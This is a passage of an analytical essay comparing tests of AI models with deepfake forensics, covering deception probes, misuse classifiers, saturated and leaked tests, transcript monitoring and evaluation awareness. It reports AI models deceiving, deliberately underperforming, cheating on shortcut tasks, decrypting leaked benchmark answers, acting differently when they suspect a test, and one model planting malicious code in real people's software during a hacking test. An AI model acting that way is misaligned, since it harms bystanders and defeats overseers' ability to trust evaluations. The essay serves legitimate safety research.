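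Auditors could help public testers by doing routine checks while institute staff concentrate on the most dangerous abilities. They may also have access to a company's security records and internal systems that an institute rarely or never sees. CAISI's mandate already includes agreements with private evaluators as well as developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute help set requirements for such firms, and that Britain's national accreditation service certify those that meet them. This would give the institute influence even over models it never tests.

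The arrangement also gives developers a new reason to turn a public tester away, since they can say that an auditor has already examined the model. Because the company chooses that auditor and can replace it, the auditor has the kind of stake in the outcome that DARPA's conflict rules barred SemaFor's evaluator from having. Financial auditors have the same conflict, and after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s Congress created a board to inspect those that audit public companies. CAISI could inspect AI auditors in a similar way, but only if it sees their work. If their reports go only to the companies that pay for them, a public tester would know that an audit had taken place but not what the auditor found.

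## Whether tests of AI models meet the same technical problems

Institutes and AI developers use detectors as well. A deception detector scores how likely it is that a model is lying, and a misuse classifier scores how likely it is that a user wants help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack. Testers also run capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something dangerous.

### New models and new settings

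Deepfake detectors trained on videos from 2019 were often no better than chance on the output of 2026 generators. Detectors of deception in AI models have a similar weakness, though there is stronger evidence that they do poorly on new kinds of lies than that they do poorly on new models.

Many deception detectors are probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. Activations are the thousands of internal numbers the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers train a probe on honest and deceptive examples, much as forensics researchers train a network on genuine and fake pictures.

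In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in which a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, was either honest or deceptive, then tested it on three other kinds of deception by the same model. The AUC was 0.87 when the model denied insider trading, 0.71 when it concealed the trading in a report, and 0.61 when it deliberately did badly on a test. Probes trained on those three kinds of deception scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations did contain the necessary information, but the first probe had partly learned features specific to role-playing.

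Yoo and Skapars nearly closed the gap by limiting the probe to a few patterns in the activations, but they needed labeled examples of the new deception to choose those patterns. When a language model chose the patterns without such examples, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for the concealed trading but only from 0.61 to 0.66 for the deliberate failures.

A shortcut may explain some of the good scores in this field. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three of five probes had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on familiar data, but the best scored only 0.72 on two unfamiliar sets combined. Four of the five still scored above 0.95 on one of the unfamiliar sets. In that set, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the instructions before them. A probe could therefore have succeeded by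 detecting an instruction to lie, much as forensic detectors succeeded by detecting JPEG compression. On the other set, where the answers differed, the best AUC was 0.71. An earlier probe had reached 0.96 on that set with a much larger model, so model size may also matter.

The broadest test comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) first instructed 31 open models to answer trivia questions honestly or falsely. All four of their lie detectors did better on more capable models, whereas deepfake detectors usually do worse on newer generators. The researchers then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. The table gives median results.

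| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Yes-or-no answers to 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
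| Judge | Another model's reading of the reasoning and answer | – | 0.82 | – | – |

The researchers trained the first three detectors separately for each model, so these declines occurred even though no detector was moved from one model to another. To find the cause, they instructed ordinary models to hide the belief about gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, which suggests that they could not detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the models' training probably caused its decline. The judge's score is partly an artifact, because the researchers kept only the cases in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, and the judge reads that reasoning.

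Some evidence suggests that detectors can transfer between models. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe built on a Qwen model that detected deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Another probe, trained only on English lies, separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. But a lie in another language can still be the same kind of lie, so this result may not extend to new kinds. A check on whether answer length explained the transfer between model families had mixed results.

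A tester could also use several specialized detectors, as MediFor's teams did. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends this after testing probes on ten sets of deceptive responses. Its most favorable comparison uses the probe that scored best on each set, but a tester who meets a new kind of lie has no scores for choosing a probe.

Misuse classifiers have similar trouble with unfamiliar requests. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares ordinary cross-validation, in which the training and test examples come from the same collections, with a stricter test, in which the test examples all come from a collection left out of training. Current classifiers did much worse on the stricter test, so part of their apparent skill came from recognizing the collections.

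A probe that detects misuse can fail simply because a prompt is long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to find requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because a simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens. If ten tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1 for a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.001 for one of 10,000. The team fixed much of this by using the highest-scoring token or short passage instead of the average, and Google now uses such probes in Gemini. The team did not solve the problem of attackers who keep changing their prompts until one works.

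### Capability tests that age

Capability tests age, as NIST's deepfake tests did, because models outgrow them or because the answers get out.

When models answer almost every question on a test correctly, the test is saturated and shows only the minimum they can do. If one model gets 97 of 100 questions right and its successor gets 99, the successor could be slightly or vastly better. AISI says in its Frontier AI Trends Report that the systems it tests now rival or surpass human experts in many domains. Tests beyond that level are more expensive to write because someone has to invent tasks that experts find hard and then check the answers.

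Test answers can leak even if nobody intends to cheat. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), the test's answers have appeared in academic papers, blog posts and on the software site GitHub, where a model can come across them while it searches. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, which takes considerable skill but not the kind BrowseComp was meant to measure.

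Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, while saturation hides further improvement. An institute may therefore not know whether a high score on an old test overstates or understates a model's ability.

### Rare events in millions of transcripts

When fakes are rare, most alarms from a forensic detector are false. The events that AI monitors are built to detect can be far rarer than fakes.

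Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the internet. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent) for Claude to review. Claude found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

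Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. If the review had wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, people would have had to read about 9,200 false reports to find the four real ones. A detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate, applied directly to the whole collection, would have raised 4.8 million false alarms.

The search provides less evidence about what it missed. It found all four known incidents, but a search that catches only 60 percent of such incidents would still find all four 13 percent of the time if its misses were independent. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may have been unusually alike. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found only three of the four because it overlooked a group of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access.

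Monitors have one advantage over newsrooms because a second check on a harmless request can take only a little computing. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds mainly to avoid false alarms, used the probe's result in clear cases, and sent the roughly 8 percent in between to a larger model. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the larger model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

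Avoiding false alarms also limits what public testers can report. AISI revised the monitor it uses to detect cheating in capability tests several times to reduce false alarms, and warns that its counts of cheating attempts are therefore lower bounds.

### Evaluation awareness

Unlike a forged picture, an AI model may behave differently during a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognize when someone is testing it. A model may mention this recognition in its output or reasoning, or it may show only in the model's activations. The essay defines "evaluation invariance" as the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A tester can trust a highly aware model's results if the model is also invariant.

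In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to a Chinese news report on it, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases in pre-release tests that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

AISI's 96 percent figure shows that the model nearly always considered the possibility that it was being tested in these tests, which is weaker than concluding that it was. The figure does not show that the model can reliably recognize tests, because it is like a detection rate without a false alarm rate. If the model also considered the possibility in 90 percent of its ordinary work, it would barely be able to tell tests from ordinary work.

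Anthropic used its models' internal states to judge whether awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice. According to Cheema, it had in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the models' behavior, or in which direction.

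Evaluation awareness appears in models from Chinese companies as well as American ones. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

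OpenAI researchers found almost the reverse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its success rate a lot, raising it if the description was correct and lowering it if the description was wrong. Models that often guessed the wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

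Both results can be true, since they come from different models and tasks. But they rule out a simple correction, such as assuming that models always look safer than they are when they detect a test. A tester would have to compare each model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, and the developer usually has the records of real use.

A model's mistaken suspicion that it is in a simulation can be dangerous too. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack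 would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model suspects a simulation.

### Where the comparison fails

An institute can often gather much more evidence than a forensic analyst. The analyst has only a finished file, while an institute with early access can run the model as often as it likes. It can change one sentence in the instructions and see whether the behavior changes, as peralice did. With an open model, or a developer's permission, it can also examine the model's activations. A forensic analyst with equivalent access would have the forger's software and could ask the forger to make the picture again under different conditions. This advantage depends on the terms of access, which vary by country.

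The second difference favors forensics, because MediFor's evaluators knew which pictures were fake. The people who made the fakes had recorded every edit, but nobody has such a record of a model's intentions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the lack of reliable labels is the main obstacle to progress in detecting strategic deception, which it defines as systematic attempts to create a false belief to achieve something.

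They give three reasons why such labels are hard to obtain. First, a model may deceive by reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may likewise have learned to respond to the name, without any idea of what Alice believes. Second, a model may be playing a role, since researchers often get models to lie by putting them in a fictional scene. Third, instructions may change what the model believes, in which case a false statement is sincere.

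Cooney and colleagues ran into this problem when they examined seven families of models other researchers had trained to deceive. They found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. One model trained to believe its user was female still assumed the user was male 23 percent of the time.

Researchers checked the beliefs of their own models indirectly, for instance by asking for a translation into French, where some verb forms depend on the speaker's gender. The models with a secret about gender acted on the trained belief in 60 percent of cases for one base model and 78 percent for the other. These rates are higher than those of earlier models, but the method is circular, because anyone who proves that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected the lie. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that they can expose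 in some other way. In forensics, this would be like testing detectors only on fakes that another detector had already caught.

Even a well-documented incident may not show why a model behaved as it did. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when AISI and Anthropic investigated the July attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

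Misuse is easier to label than motive but harder than forgery. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automatic judges that decide whether an attack on a model's safeguards has succeeded. The judges define success differently, so one can count a response as a success while another rejects it. An attack's reported success rate can therefore change with the judge, even if the model's responses stay the same. SemaFor had a similar problem with characterization.

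A capability test differs from forensics in a more basic way, because it measures how much a system can do rather than separating fake files from genuine ones. Its typical error is to miss an ability because the testers prompted the model badly or the model held back. Detection and false alarm rates become relevant only when someone bases a decision on the score, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any model above 50 percent. That rule would miss a dangerous model that scored below the threshold and raise a false alarm for a harmless one that scored above it. Forensics offers little guidance on where to set the threshold, since the harm depends on what people do with the model.

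### Four candidate lessons

Both fields offer good support for keeping tests hidden and renewing them regularly. In Facebook's deepfake challenge, the detectors' ranking changed greatly on hidden videos, and BrowseComp shows what can happen when answers are public. But outsiders cannot check a hidden test. Mahoney and Chan exposed the flaws in DARPA's intrusion data because they had the data, and Cooney and colleagues found an error in an earlier deception study because its code was public. Renewing tests also makes it hard to compare results from one year to the next, as happened in MediFor. An institute could reduce both problems by publishing each test after retiring it and running some older models on its replacement. Secrecy would still not prevent a model from suspecting that it is being tested.

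Paying for attackers, as DARPA did when it hired suppliers of new fakes, also seems to work for testing AI models. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's own attackers found a general way around one model's safeguards in minutes. They needed several hours for a model from the next generation, about 40 times as long. In December 2025 AISI published the results of a game that tested ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform.

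Hiring attackers is a good way to find weaknesses but a poor way to certify that none remain, because an attacker's failure proves little. AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested, and the hours it took depended partly on its team's skill. Attack teams that train deceptive models also have much less computing power and data than frontier developers, as Cooney and colleagues point out, so their models may be easier to catch than a deceptive frontier model.

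Examples like MediFor's best video detector, which had a high AUC but missed most fakes at a low false alarm rate, support reporting results at fixed false alarm rates. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) argues that detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) should be judged under the conditions in which companies would use them. The Apollo probe, for example, had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies but a balanced accuracy of 0.52. If its false alarm rate was 1 percent, as intended, it caught only about 5 percent of the lies.

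A false alarm rate fixed on one collection may not hold on another. Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds on answers to ordinary requests, and honest answers to questions about secrets may get different scores. They also found an error in how the earlier study calculated its false alarm rate. The study had reported a detection rate of at least 96 percent at 1 percent false alarms, but its code had set the threshold using the scores of single tokens instead of the average score of each response. With the correct calculation, the detection rate fell to 73.2 percent. McHugh had criticized DARPA's intrusion tests for a similar confusion about what to count.

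Measuring very low false-alarm rates also takes many transcripts. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one honest transcript in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 honest transcripts and no false alarms. Developers have that many, but an institute may not. Detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate are still more informative than an AUC alone, provided the tester states what the detector was counting and on what material. Such rates do not apply to capability tests that only produce a score.

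The lesson about funding maintenance depends most on the institution. SemaFor's detectors needed retraining after its funding ended, while AISI has no end date and already maintains its testing software, more of which it released to the public in June 2026. A skeptic could reasonably say that permanent institutes have solved this problem and that only short research grants, such as those from AI Forge, still have it.

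AISI's recent experience suggests that a permanent budget does not make upkeep easy. After the July incident, it paused its riskiest hacking tests and had several teams rework their security, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the teams tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. AISI could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October. It had the staff for the repairs, but companies kept releasing models in the meantime, and the repairs took time away from testing them. A separate maintenance budget would ease that conflict, as long as it did not also keep saturated tests running.
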